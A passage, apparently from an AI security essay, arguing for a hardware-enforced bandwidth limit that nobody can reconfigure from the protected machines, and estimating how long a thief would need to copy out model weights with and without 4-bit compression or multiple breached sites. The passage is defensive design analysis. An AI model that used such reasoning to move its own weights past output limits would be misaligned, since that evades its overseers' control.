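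The limit has to be enforced by hardware that nobody can reconfigure from the protected machines. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy out the full weights. Compressing them to 4 bits each would cut this to five years, with some loss of quality. If the thief had also broken into ten sites running the model, it would take six months.
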